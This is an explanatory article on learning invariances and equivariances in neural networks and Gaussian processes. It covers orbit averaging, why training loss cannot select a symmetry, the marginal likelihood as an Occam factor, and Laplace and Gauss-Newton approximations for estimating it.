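# Learning invariances from data with the marginal likelihood and Laplace approximations

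## What are invariance and equivariance, and why can the training loss not choose between them?

A model is invariant to a change in its input if the change leaves its output the same. A model that names the animal in a photo should give the same name when the animal moves a few pixels to the left, and a model that predicts a molecule's energy should give the same energy however the molecule is rotated. A model with the right invariance can apply what it learns from one example to every shifted or rotated version of that example, so it usually needs fewer examples. Engineers have mostly chosen invariances by hand. Invariance learning aims to choose them automatically from data. One approach uses Bayesian model selection, a statistical method for comparing models with different assumptions.

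The models here are mostly neural networks. A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as a score for each possible label. The weights θ are the thousands or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs match the training labels.

### Groups, orbits and two kinds of symmetry

A transformation is a function that turns one input into another, for instance by rotating an image 90 degrees or moving it three pixels to the right. Most of the theory concerns sets of transformations that form a group. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, list the four conditions for a group. Applying any two transformations in the set one after the other must be equivalent to applying a single transformation in the set. When three are applied in order, it must not matter whether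 the first two or the last two are combined first. The set must contain the transformation that does nothing, and for every transformation it must contain one that undoes it. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group, but rotations of at most 30 degrees in either direction do not, because two 20-degree turns in the same direction make a 40-degree turn.

The orbit of an input is the set of all inputs that the group can produce from it. Under the four-member rotation group, the orbit of a handwritten 2 is four images, and under all rotations the orbit is the 2 at every angle.

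A function f is invariant to a group if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in the group, which means that f has a single value on each orbit. It is equivariant if

f(gx) = g f(x),

where the g on the right stands for the matching transformation of the output. Image segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to which object, calls for equivariance: if the photograph turns by 30 degrees, the marked region should turn by 30 degrees too. For a molecule, the energy should be invariant to rotation, while the forces on the atoms are arrows in space and should rotate with it. Lippmann and Hamprecht treat invariance as the special case of equivariance in which the group acts on outputs by doing nothing. Many networks use both properties, with equivariant layers that keep track of position or orientation and a last step, such as an average over all positions, that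 throws this information away.

Ordinary layers do not have these properties by default. The ReLU function, a common building block of networks, replaces every negative number with zero. Lippmann and Hamprecht apply it to the point (1, 1), which it leaves unchanged. If they first rotate the point by 180 degrees, to (−1, −1), the result is (0, 0), whereas an equivariant function would have given (−1, −1).

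Exact invariance to a whole group is often too strong. A handwritten 2 is still a 2 at any angle, but a 6 turned upside down is a 9. With this pair of digits van der Wilk, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood*, motivated a weaker property, which they call insensitivity and which others call soft invariance. The output may change when the input does, but a large change must be improbable:

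P( [f(x) − f(t(x))]² > L ) < ε, for a random transformation t from a distribution p(t).

L sets what counts as a large change, and ε sets how often one may happen. If p(t) contains only tilts of up to 30 degrees, a classifier can meet the condition for a tilted 6 and still give a different answer for a 9.

How much invariance a task needs depends on its labels as well as its images. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (Benton, Finzi et al., 2020) illustrates this with three datasets. Full rotation invariance suits a version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, with each digit rotated by a random angle. In the second dataset, two video-game characters, Mario and Iggy, appear either roughly upright or roughly upside down, and the label records both the character and its orientation. Tilting an image by up to 45 degrees leaves the label correct, but a half turn makes it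 wrong. The third dataset consists of photographs of faces labelled with their angle of rotation, so any rotation invariance would destroy information that the model has to predict.

### Three ways to give a network a symmetry

The first way is to build the symmetry into the layers. Convolution, used in most image-recognition networks, does this for translation, and van der Ouderaa, Immer and van der Wilk (2023) show in *Learning Layer-wise Equivariances Automatically using Gradients* how it arises from a fully connected layer. Suppose the layer turns an image of X by Y pixels with C channels (three for a colour image) into a map of the same size with C′ channels. For each pair of input and output channels, it has a separate weight for every pair of input and output positions, which gives C′CX²Y² weights. Shifting the input shifts the output equally if and only if each weight depends only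 on the offset between the two positions. Position pairs with the same offset then share a weight, which reduces the count to C′CXY and makes the layer a convolution. In practice, designers also set the weights to zero outside a small window of S by S offsets, which leaves C′CS². For a 32 by 32 colour image and 16 output channels, the three counts are about 50 million, about 49,000 and, with a 3 by 3 window, 432.

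The same construction extends to other groups. A group convolution stores one copy of each feature map for every member of the group and shares weights across the copies, so it needs more memory and computation as the group grows. These symmetries are exact, even for inputs unlike the training data. But Lippmann and Hamprecht also report that the specialised layers for 3D rotation often run slowly on current hardware and need careful tuning.

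Data augmentation leaves the architecture unchanged. Each time a training image comes up, the training program applies a random transformation to it and keeps the label, so the weights must work for many versions of the same digit. This can be done with any architecture and any group, but the resulting symmetry is only approximate and may fail away from the training data. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) describes hard-wiring as restricting which functions a network can represent, and augmentation as supplying extra data that steer training towards the desired ones.

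Training can bring a model close to exact symmetry. Shen, Nowara and Maser (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, derived a measure of the percentage of the loss that comes from imperfect symmetry. On three kinds of molecular task, that share fell to 2% or less of the held-out loss within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, across a range of model and dataset sizes. They attribute this speed to the symmetry being easier to learn than the main prediction task.

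The remaining way is to average the network's outputs over transformed copies of the input, and most methods that learn invariances rest on it. Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, write it as

f̂(x; θ, η) = E[ f(x′; θ) ], with x′ ~ p(x′ | x, η).

In this formula, f is an ordinary network with no built-in symmetry. The augmentation distribution p(x′ | x, η) generates transformed copies x′ of the input x, and E is the average over those copies. The invariance parameters η set which transformations occur and how large they can be. If the distribution is uniform over the orbit of x, f̂ is exactly invariant because x and a rotated copy of x have the same orbit, so the average covers the same inputs for both.

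A narrower distribution gives soft invariance. Suppose the copies are rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. The copies of an upright 6 then have tilts from −30 to 30 degrees, and those of a 6 that already leans by 10 degrees have tilts from −20 to 40. The ranges share five sixths of their length, so f̂ averages mostly the same terms for both images. A 9, treated as a 6 turned through 180 degrees, has copies from 150 to 210 degrees. None of these are copies of the upright 6, so f̂ can give the 9 a different label. If the rotation limit exceeds 90 degrees, the copies of the 6 and the 9 overlap, and at 180 degrees they coincide and f̂ can no longer tell the digits apart.

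For images, Benton and colleagues and Immer and colleagues both use six invariance parameters: horizontal shift, vertical shift, rotation, horizontal scaling, vertical scaling and shear. To make one copy, the program draws six random numbers ε₁ to ε₆ between −1 and 1 and applies the transformation

exp( Σᵢ εᵢ ηᵢ Gᵢ ),

where each Gᵢ is a fixed 3 by 3 matrix that generates one type of transformation and exp is the matrix exponential. Setting an ηᵢ to zero switches its transformation off. Setting the rotation parameter to π, with the others at zero, gives every angle with equal probability. The copy changes smoothly with η, which makes it possible to adjust η by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that also adjusts the weights.

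Unlike ordinary augmentation, averaging makes the copies part of the model, so they are used for every prediction as well as during training. An exact average usually takes too much computation, so Immer and colleagues used 20 to 31 random copies in their main image experiments, which increases the computation needed to run the network by the same factor. Benton and colleagues also give an equivariant version, E[ g⁻¹ f(gx) ], which undoes each transformation on the output before averaging.

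### Choosing a symmetry

None of this settles which symmetry a network should have, and researchers disagree about whether to build one in even where the physics is clear. AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, dropped built-in rotation and translation symmetry because its designers found it unnecessary, and relied on augmentation instead. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe the evidence on built-in rotation equivariance as conflicting and reject any general rule for or against it. In some comparisons, the accuracy of equivariant networks improves faster as data accumulate, while augmentation does better when data are few.

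Fully imposing a symmetry that holds only in part has a clear drawback. *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, a 2025 paper on data whose orientations are not random, proves that the training updates of an equivariant network do not depend on the orientation of each example when the loss has the same symmetry. The network therefore loses whatever the orientation could have revealed about the label, as with the 6 and the 9. In *On Equivariant Model Selection through the Lens of Uncertainty*, van der Linden, Timans and colleagues (2025) also start from the observation that a wrong constraint can harm a model's predictions.

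The standard way to make such a choice depends on the distinction between weights and hyperparameters. Training sets the weights θ by minimising the training loss, which measures the mismatch between outputs and labels. For classification, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct labels, so minimising it maximises the likelihood of the training data. Hyperparameters are settings that stay fixed while the weights change, such as the number of layers or, in an averaged network, η.

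To choose hyperparameters, practitioners fit the weights on training data and compare settings on separate validation data. They then measure the final model's error on test data that played no part in any choice. Every setting needs its own training run, so a full grid with five candidate values for each of the six invariance parameters takes 15,625 runs. Holding out validation data also leaves fewer examples for training, which hurts most when data are scarce, and that is also when an invariance would help most.

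It would be far cheaper to treat η like the weights and adjust everything together to minimise the training loss. This fails.

### Why the best training fit never favours a constraint

Compare the free network with a constrained one, and suppose that every function the constrained network can represent is also one that the free network can represent. Then

lowest training loss (constrained) ≥ lowest training loss (free),

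because the minimum over a set cannot be lower than the minimum over a larger set that contains it. The inequality holds whether the symmetry is real or not. A true invariance can at best tie.

For convolutions the containment is exact, since a convolution is a fully connected layer in which many weights are equal. For averaged networks it is approximate, and it requires the free network to be flexible enough to represent its own average. This is a mild assumption for networks like the ResNets (a common deep architecture for images) that Immer and colleagues trained, which could fit their training data with 100% accuracy. The argument also concerns only the best possible fit. *A Tale of Two Symmetries*, a 2025 paper that treats an equivariant architecture as a constrained version of a larger one, proves that the constraint can create spurious minima, points where training may stop short of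 the best solution. In such cases the constrained network's training loss ends up even higher.

Models that fit the training data about equally well can perform very differently on new data. Van der Wilk and colleagues fitted a function of two coordinates whose value stays the same when the coordinates swap places. They used two Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model for unknown functions, only one of which had this symmetry built in. Both fitted the training points very well. The model without the symmetry fitted them marginally better, but it generalised much worse because a training point on one side of the diagonal gave it no information about the mirror-image point on the other side.

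Immer and colleagues trained a neural network by maximum likelihood on MNIST digits, each rotated by a random angle between −180 and 180 degrees. The angle carries no information about the label in this dataset, so full rotation invariance is the right choice, even though some 6s and 9s become hard to tell apart. All six invariance parameters started at zero and stayed there, including the one for rotation. They explain that a flexible network can fit the rotated digits without any invariance, and that a positive η makes fitting harder because it restricts the function and adds noise from the random copies.

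The experiment is a single demonstration on a simple dataset, but a measurement by Benton and colleagues on the Mario and Iggy images suggests the same mechanism. They computed the training loss for increasingly wide ranges of rotation. The loss was flat as long as the rotations left the labels correct, and rose sharply once they did not. The training loss therefore penalises an invariance that contradicts the labels. Within the range that the labels allow, the loss is almost the same for a wide invariance, a narrow one or none, and the noise from sampling favours none.

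When two models fit the training data equally well, choosing between their invariances requires another criterion. One option is to compare the models on validation data. Van der Wilk and colleagues proposed using the marginal likelihood, which requires only the training data. It is the probability that a model gives to those data after averaging over all the functions it could have learned.

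## Why does the marginal likelihood favour an invariance that holds?

The marginal likelihood combines two parts of a model. The likelihood p(y | θ, η) is the probability of the training labels y for particular weights θ and invariance parameters η. The prior p(θ) is a probability distribution over the weights, which describes how plausible each setting is before any labels arrive. Averaging the likelihood over the prior gives

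p(y | η) = ∫ p(y | θ, η) p(θ) dθ.

Every term also depends on the inputs x, which the notation leaves out.

Maximum likelihood training depends only on the best θ, whereas the marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over all θ, weighted by the prior. A single θ that fits very well therefore adds little if the prior puts most of its probability elsewhere. Rasmussen and Ghahramani, in *Occam's Razor*, describe the marginal likelihood as the probability that a model with weights drawn at random from the prior generates exactly the training labels.

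A model that can generate many different data sets has to divide its probability among them. *Bayesian model choice*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, illustrates this with dice. A computer picks either a ten-sided or a million-sided die, with equal probability, and rolls a 5. The first die produces a 5 with probability 1/10 and the second with probability 1/1,000,000, so the ten-sided die is 100,000 times more probable given this roll. An invariant model is like the ten-sided die because it can only generate labels that agree, up to noise, across each orbit. It therefore gives each such data set a higher probability than a model without this constraint does.

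### Two inputs related by a symmetry

The smallest example has two inputs, x and x′, that a symmetry maps onto each other, such as the same object photographed at two angles. The target for each input is the value of a function f at that input plus random noise of variance 0.1. Under the prior, f(x) and f(x′) are each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. They are independent in the free model and equal in the invariant model.

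The two targets then have a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a 2 by 2 covariance matrix C. Its diagonal entries are 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 in both models. The off-diagonal entries are 0 in the free model and 1 in the invariant one. The log marginal likelihood has a closed form, which Rasmussen (2023), in *Gaussian Processes*, splits into a term for the fit to the data, a term for complexity and a constant:

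log p(y) = −½ yᵀC⁻¹y − ½ log|C| − log 2π.

|C| is the determinant of C and measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible targets. It is 1.21 for the free model and 0.21 for the invariant one. The constant is −1.838 in every row below.

| Targets | Model | Fit term | Complexity term | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | free | −0.909 | −0.095 | −2.842 |
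| (1, 1) | invariant | −0.476 | +0.780 | −1.534 |
| (1, −1) | free | −0.909 | −0.095 | −2.842 |
| (1, −1) | invariant | −10.000 | +0.780 | −11.058 |

For the targets (1, 1), both models can fit the data perfectly by setting f(x) = f(x′) = 1, so the training loss can't be used to choose between them. But the marginal likelihood is 3.7 times higher for the invariant model (a difference of 1.31 in the logarithm). For the targets (1, −1), the invariant model's marginal likelihood is lower by a factor of about 3,700.

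The two factors differ so much because agreement is weak evidence for invariance. Two independent values can be close by chance, but under the invariant model a gap of 2 between the targets could only come from noise, and it would be about 4.5 standard deviations wide. The logarithms of the factors add across independent pairs, so one pair that clearly contradicts the invariance outweighs six that agree with it.

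### Predicting each point from the earlier ones

By the product rule of probability, the marginal likelihood of N data points is also

p(y | η) = p(y₁ | η) · p(y₂ | y₁, η) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, η) · … · p(y_N | y₁, …, y_{N−1}, η).

Each factor is the probability that the model gives to one point after learning from the points before it. The order of the points does not change the product.

In the example, both models predict the first target from the prior alone, with mean 0 and variance 1.1. Suppose both targets turn out to be 1. The first then has log probability −1.42 under either model. In the free model, the first target gives no information about x′, so the prediction for the second target is unchanged and adds another −1.42, for a total of −2.84. The invariant model predicts the second target with mean 0.91 and variance 0.19, which gives it a log probability of −0.11 and a total of −1.53.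 If the second target had been −1, its log probability under the invariant model would have been −9.64.

This form connects the marginal likelihood to generalisation, because it adds up how well the model predicts each point before seeing it, without setting any data aside. Van der Wilk and colleagues use this to explain why the symmetric model had the higher marginal likelihood on the function that stays the same when its two coordinates are swapped. If the points above the diagonal come first, the model without the symmetry predicts those below it almost as vaguely as its prior does, while the symmetric model predicts them confidently and correctly. A model that forced the function to change sign across the diagonal would have predicted the points below it confidently but wrongly, which would have lowered its marginal likelihood.

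The product form resembles leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each point from all the others and not only the earlier ones. Williams (2006), in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, compares the two and expects cross-validation to be more reliable when the model's assumptions are wrong. The marginal likelihood also includes the first few predictions, which depend almost entirely on the prior. For this reason, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, dispute that it measures how well a trained model will generalise.

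### The Occam factor

Occam's razor is the principle that, among explanations that fit equally well, one should prefer the simplest. MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), showed how the marginal likelihood, which he calls the evidence, applies it without any added penalty. Suppose the model has one weight, and the data leave only a narrow range of values plausible. The integral is then roughly the height of a peak times its width:

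evidence ≈ best-fit likelihood × Occam factor.

If the prior is uniform over a range of width Δ₀, and the data narrow this range to a width Δ, the Occam factor is Δ/Δ₀. A model that allowed a hundred distinguishable settings, only one of which survives the data, has an Occam factor of 1/100. With several weights the factors multiply. If the distribution of the weights after training, called the posterior, is Gaussian, then

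Occam factor = p(θ*) (2π)^{k/2} |A|^{−1/2},

where θ* is the most probable setting of the k weights and A is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at θ*. For linear models with Gaussian noise, like those in the example, the formula is exact.

With the targets (1, 1), the best-fit likelihoods are nearly the same, 1.47 for the free model and 1.56 for the invariant one. (They can exceed 1 because they are probability densities.) The fitted values in both models are slightly below 1 because the prior pulls them towards zero. The free model has two unknown values, each with an Occam factor of 0.20, which multiply to 0.04. The invariant model has only one, with an Occam factor of 0.14. This gap in Occam factors accounts for almost all of the difference in marginal likelihood.

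Counting parameters does not give the same answer in general. Rasmussen and Ghahramani fitted 24 noisy points from a step function with sums of sine and cosine waves, and varied the highest frequency included. When the prior allowed all frequencies the same amplitude, the marginal likelihood peaked at around the sixth frequency and fell beyond it. When the prior shrank the higher frequencies strongly enough, the marginal likelihood stayed flat as they added more, because the extra parameters hardly changed which functions were probable under the prior. They conclude that the penalty applies to the complexity of functions, whatever the number of parameters.

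A network that averages its outputs over transformed copies of the input has as many weights as the same network without averaging, so counting weights gives no reason to prefer it. But averaging changes the prior over functions. In *Noether's Razor*, van der Ouderaa, van der Wilk and de Haan (2024) describe this as cutting away prior probability from functions that lack the symmetry.

They also measured the effect in neural networks that learn the motion of three oscillating bodies. Their training objective, a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, consists of a fit term and a penalty for moving away from the prior. The network without symmetry and the one with the correct symmetry built in had almost the same fit term (12.04 and 12.15), but the penalty was 5.27 for the first and 2.21 for the second. A network that learned its symmetry had a penalty of 2.53 and less than half the test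 error of the network without symmetry.

### Choosing how much invariance

Let ρ be the prior correlation between f(x) and f(x′). The free model has ρ = 0, the exactly invariant model has ρ = 1, and values in between express soft invariance. The covariance matrix C now has 1.1 on the diagonal and ρ elsewhere.

For the targets (1, 1), the marginal likelihood rises all the way to ρ = 1. For (1, −1) it falls from ρ = 0 onwards. The targets (1, 0) agree only in part, and for them

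log p(y | ρ) = −0.55/s − ½ log s − log 2π, where s = 1.21 − ρ².

The first term favours a large s and the second a small one. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = 1.1, so ρ² = 0.11 and ρ ≈ 0.33. The best possible fit to the training data is the same for every ρ below 1, because the model can represent f(x) = 1 and f(x′) = 0 exactly. A perfect fit is impossible only at ρ = 1.

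Two data points provide little information about ρ, however. The log marginal likelihood is almost the same at ρ = 0.33 (−2.386) and ρ = 0 (−2.388), but clearly lower under exact invariance (−3.68). Every value of ρ from 0 to 0.8 gives at least 87% of the maximum marginal likelihood.

A fully Bayesian treatment would keep this uncertainty by placing a prior on ρ, weighting each value by its marginal likelihood, and averaging the predictions. With a uniform prior between 0 and 1, the average value of ρ after seeing the targets (1, 0) is about 0.46. Most methods for learning invariances instead pick the single value with the highest marginal likelihood, here 0.33. This approach, called type-II maximum likelihood or empirical Bayes, integrates over the weights θ and maximises over the hyperparameters η.

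The shortcut avoids a second integral, which is usually hard, and allows gradient descent on η. Williams reports a test that involved predicting a torque in a robot arm from 21 measurements, with 44,484 training examples. The model had 23 hyperparameters, far too many for a grid search. Maximising the marginal likelihood gave about the same accuracy as maximising the leave-one-out score, and took less time.

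In some problems, the marginal likelihood is also guaranteed to favour the right model as the data set grows. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of estimating how many dimensions a noisy set of points really occupies. With more data, the marginal likelihood converges on the true number, whereas maximum likelihood always selects the largest number allowed.

Maximising over η brings back the risk of overfitting that integration had removed. MacKay describes an extreme case, which he credits to E. T. Jaynes. Under the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, the data had to be exactly what they turned out to be, so its marginal likelihood is higher than that of any sensible model. A search over a rich enough family of priors will end up with something like it. In a fully Bayesian comparison such hypotheses do no harm, because there are so many of them that each must start with a tiny prior probability, but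 type-II maximum likelihood leaves out those prior probabilities.

The usual defence against overfitting is to keep η low-dimensional. According to the Edinburgh notes, fitting a few hyperparameters is less prone to overfitting than fitting all the weights, though not immune to it. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues hypothesise that learning symmetries will also cause little overfitting, because η has few dimensions while the integral covers the many weights. Learning six invariance parameters from 60,000 images leaves the model far from the Sure Thing, whereas learning a separate invariance for each image would bring it close.

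### Invariant Gaussian processes

For most models the integral can't be computed exactly, so in 2018 Van der Wilk and colleagues worked with Gaussian processes, for which good approximations already existed. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. The two-point example is a Gaussian process seen at only two inputs.

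A common choice is the RBF kernel,

k(x, x′) = v² exp( −‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ² ),

under which nearby inputs have similar values. The length scale ℓ sets what counts as nearby. A very short ℓ allows an almost exact fit to any data, but as Rasmussen shows, the marginal likelihood does not favour it.

The kernel also determines whether functions drawn from the prior are invariant. Ginsbourger, Roustant and Durrande (2013) discuss the exact condition for a finite group in *Invariances of random fields paths, with applications in Gaussian Process Regression*. Functions from a zero-mean process are invariant, with probability 1, if and only if k(gx, x′) = k(x, x′) for every transformation g and all inputs x and x′, so transforming one argument alone must leave the kernel unchanged. The RBF kernel meets a weaker condition, that rotating both inputs together leaves it unchanged. This makes a function and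 its rotated version equally probable, but neither needs to be invariant. The free model in the two-point example is also symmetric in this weak sense.

To build a kernel that meets the stronger condition, start with a function g from an ordinary Gaussian process with kernel k_g, and sum it over the orbit of each input:

f(x) = Σ g(xₐ), over all xₐ in the orbit of x.

Sums of Gaussian variables are Gaussian, so f is also a Gaussian process. Its kernel is the double sum

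k_f(x, x′) = Σ Σ k_g(xₐ, x′ₐ),

over all pairs that take one point from the orbit of x and one from the orbit of x′. If the orbit is {x, x′} and g has variance 1 and independent values at the two points, then f(x) and f(x′) both equal g(x) + g(x′). Each has variance 2 and so does their covariance, which makes the correlation 1.

*Symmetry-Aware Bayesian Optimization via Max Kernels* (2025) replaces the double sum with the largest value of the base kernel over all pairs, and proves that this gives an invariant Gaussian process under certain conditions. One condition is that the inputs can be mapped to a space where the distance between two points equals the smallest distance between their orbits. The maximum keeps the prior variance the same everywhere, whereas the double sum makes it larger where the points of an orbit lie closer together.

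For soft invariance, van der Wilk and colleagues let the sum run over any chosen set of points, which need not be a full orbit. In the continuous case it becomes an average over a probability density p(xₐ | x), the augmentation distribution:

k_f(x, x′) = ∫∫ p(xₐ | x) p(x′ₐ | x′) k_g(xₐ, x′ₐ) dxₐ dx′ₐ.

The more the augmentation distributions of two inputs overlap, the higher the correlation ρ between their function values in the two-point example. If f(x) = 0.854 g(x) + 0.146 g(x′) and f(x′) = 0.146 g(x) + 0.854 g(x′), the correlation between f(x) and f(x′) is 0.33.

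They also connect the kernel to their definition of insensitivity, which limits the probability of a large change in the output. For a kernel with variance 1 and any positive number c,

P( [f(x) − f(xₐ)]² > 2c (1 − r) ) < 1/c,

where r is the average correlation between f(x) and f(xₐ) over random copies xₐ. If r is 0.95, then with c = 10 a squared change of more than 1 has a probability below 10%. Fixing the variance at 1 is essential to this argument. Without it, averaging over many distant points would make every function insensitive by making it almost constant. In practice the method needs no such rule, because the marginal likelihood also sets the scale of the kernel, and a constant function would fit the labels badly.

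### Computing the marginal likelihood from random copies

Three obstacles made this kernel hard to use on real images. With N training points, computation of the exact marginal likelihood grows with N³. The closed form also assumes Gaussian noise, which class labels do not have. The third obstacle, which was specific to invariance, was that the double integral over images has no closed form, and a double sum over an orbit of P points takes P² kernel evaluations for each pair of images.

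An existing technique, variational inference with inducing points, deals with the first two. It summarises what the model has learned by the function's values u at M chosen inputs, where M is much smaller than N, and it describes those values by an adjustable Gaussian distribution q(u). This gives a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood:

log p(y) ≥ Σₙ E_q[ log p(yₙ | f(xₙ)) ] − KL[ q(u) ‖ p(u) ].

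The sum increases as the model fits the training data better. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q has moved from the prior and acts as the Occam factor. The program maximises the bound over q and the kernel's parameters together. Because the first term is a sum over training points, each step needs only a random batch of them. The bound can lie further below the true value for one kernel than for another, and van der Wilk and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the hyperparameters, though adding inducing points reduces the bias.

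To deal with the double integral, they placed the inducing points on g, the function before averaging. The covariance between f(x) and g(z) then needs only one average over copies of x, and the covariance between two inducing values needs no averaging. The double integral remains only in the variance of f at each training point and in certain products of averages.

For these they proved that a random estimate is enough if it is unbiased, meaning correct on average. The estimate comes from drawing S copies of the image, evaluating the integrand for every pair of different copies, and averaging the S(S − 1) results. It must leave out pairs of a copy with itself. In the two-point example with equal weights, the true variance of f(x) is 0.5, but an estimate from two copies that included these self-pairs would average 0.75, because each self-pair contributes 1.

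With Gaussian noise, the whole estimate stays unbiased because of how the bound depends on these quantities. Each copy changes smoothly with the invariance parameters, so gradient steps on the bound adjust those parameters too. For two-class problems, they rewrote the logistic likelihood as a mixture of Gaussian forms, which loosened the bound. They had no such method for ten classes, so they treated the labels as numerical targets with Gaussian noise.

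### Results on handwritten digits

Other methods could already classify MNIST accurately by 2018, but van der Wilk and colleagues chose it because it is hard for a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel. This let them measure how much a learned invariance helps.

In their first test, they rotated each digit by a random angle, up to 90 degrees either way in one data set and up to 180 in another, so the correct maximum angle was known. They trained a classifier to tell odd digits from even ones, with the maximum angle of rotation as the only invariance parameter. Training with the bound gave approximately the right value for 90 degrees and an underestimate for 180. They had expected very large angles to cause trouble because a rotated 6 can look like a 9, and the two differ in parity. In both cases the learned invariance gave a much lower test error than the plain RBF kernel, and a higher bound.

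On ordinary MNIST with all ten classes, the plain RBF kernel misclassified 2.15% of the test images (± 0.03). Learning only a range of rotations gave 2.08% (± 0.06), barely distinguishable from the baseline. Learning ranges for shifts, scaling and shear as well reduced the error to 1.35% (± 0.07), 37% fewer mistakes than the plain kernel. Learning small local distortions of the image gave 1.47% (± 0.05). Upright digits vary more in slant and stretch than in angle, so the small gain from rotation makes sense. A wide range of starting values gave similar results, and no run needed validation data.

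In the third experiment, on MNIST digits rotated to arbitrary angles, every invariant kernel beat the RBF kernel by a wide margin, but a kernel with full rotation invariance fixed in advance did better than the kernels that learned their invariance. The bound was also highest for the fixed kernel, so it ranked the models correctly, but the optimiser failed to reach the best one. Van der Wilk and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of adjusting the invariance, the kernel and q at the same time. Williams had already warned that the marginal likelihood of a Gaussian process can have several peaks, each corresponding to a different interpretation of the data.

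The argument for the marginal likelihood also applies to models other than Gaussian processes. Van der Wilk and colleagues remark in a footnote that a neural network could replace the Gaussian process if someone found an accurate estimate of the network's marginal likelihood.

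## How does the Laplace approximation estimate the marginal likelihood of a neural network?

The marginal likelihood of a neural network is an integral over all its weights that has no closed form. The Laplace approximation replaces the function inside the integral with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature at the peak. A Gaussian has a known integral, so the estimate needs only the best-fitting weights and the curvature around them. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) introduced the method to neural networks. Computing the exact curvature was feasible for the small networks of the time but is infeasible for modern ones. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (Immer, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) made the method practical for image classifiers with a million weights or more.

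### Fitting a Gaussian to the peak

The function to integrate is the likelihood times the prior. Suppose the prior gives each of the P weights a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/δ. The number δ is the prior precision, and

log p(θ) = −½ δ‖θ‖² + (P/2) log(δ/2π),

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The first term is the same as weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Ordinary training with weight decay therefore maximises

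L(θ) = log p(y | θ, η) + log p(θ),

which is the logarithm of the function to integrate. Let θ* be the weights at the maximum. A second-order Taylor expansion around them gives

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) − ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*).

H is the Hessian, the P by P matrix of second derivatives of −L at θ*. There is no first-order term because the gradient is zero at a maximum. The exponential of this expression is a Gaussian bump of height exp(L(θ*)), and its integral is

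exp(L(θ*)) · (2π)^{P/2} · |H|^{−1/2}.

Taking the logarithm and inserting the prior cancels the factors of 2π and leaves

log p(y | η) ≈ log p(y | θ*, η) − ½ δ‖θ*‖² − ½ log|H/δ|.

Training already maximises the sum of the first two terms. Only the third term requires the curvature, and it becomes more negative as the peak narrows relative to the prior. The second and third terms together are the logarithm of the Occam factor.

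H is the sum of the curvature of the negative log likelihood and δ times the identity matrix. If λ₁ to λ_P are the eigenvalues of the first part, meaning its curvature along P perpendicular directions in weight space, the third term equals

−½ Σᵢ log(1 + λᵢ/δ).

A direction in weight space that the data do not constrain has λ = 0 and adds no penalty, so adding weights does not by itself lower the estimate.

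A model with a single weight θ shows how accurate the approximation can be. Suppose the model gives a positive label the probability 1/(1 + e^{−θ}), δ = 1, and the data are one positive label. The exact marginal likelihood is 0.5 because the prior is symmetric around zero. The posterior is highest at θ* = 0.40, where the log likelihood is −0.51 and the prior term is −0.08. The curvature there is 1.24, so the third term is −0.11. The three terms add up to −0.70, so the estimated marginal likelihood is 0.496.

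The posterior over a network's weights has many peaks, and the Laplace approximation covers only one of them. For instance, swapping two hidden neurons along with their weights produces another peak of the same height.

In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay also used the eigenvalues to count how many weights the data determine. Each direction contributes λᵢ/(λᵢ + δ), which is between 0 and 1, and the sum γ is the effective number of parameters. Setting the derivative of the estimate with respect to δ to zero gives δ‖θ*‖² = γ, a rule for choosing the weight decay without validation data.

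He tested the estimate on about a hundred networks of varying complexity, all trained on the same interpolation problem. The networks that fitted the training data best did not have the lowest test error, but the estimate correlated extremely well with test error. The correlation was much weaker when he forced all weights to decay at the same rate. The estimate depends on the prior, and a prior that suits the network badly makes it a worse predictor of test error.

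### Replacing the Hessian

Two problems make the Hessian of a modern network hard to use. The first is its size. A ResNet-20, a small image network by current standards, has 268,393 weights, so its Hessian has 72 billion entries, which take 288 gigabytes to store at four bytes each. Computing the determinant takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of weights.

The other problem is that curvature can be negative. It can't be at an exact maximum of L, but training rarely stops there. Along a direction of negative curvature, the fitted function rises without limit instead of forming a bump, so the integral is infinite. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) gives this reason for replacing the Hessian with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN). *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the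 GGN as the most common replacement.

To see what the GGN leaves out, apply the chain rule to the negative log likelihood. Its second derivative has two parts. One contains only first derivatives of the network, and the other contains second derivatives of the network, weighted by its prediction errors. The GGN keeps the first part:

H ≈ Σₙ J(xₙ)ᵀ Λₙ J(xₙ) + δI.

The Jacobian J(xₙ) contains the derivative of each network output with respect to each weight for the input xₙ, with one row per output and one column per weight. Λₙ is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log likelihood with respect to the outputs. For numerical targets with noise variance σ², it is the identity matrix divided by σ², and for classification it depends on the predicted class probabilities. Λₙ has no negative eigenvalues in either case, so the GGN has none either.

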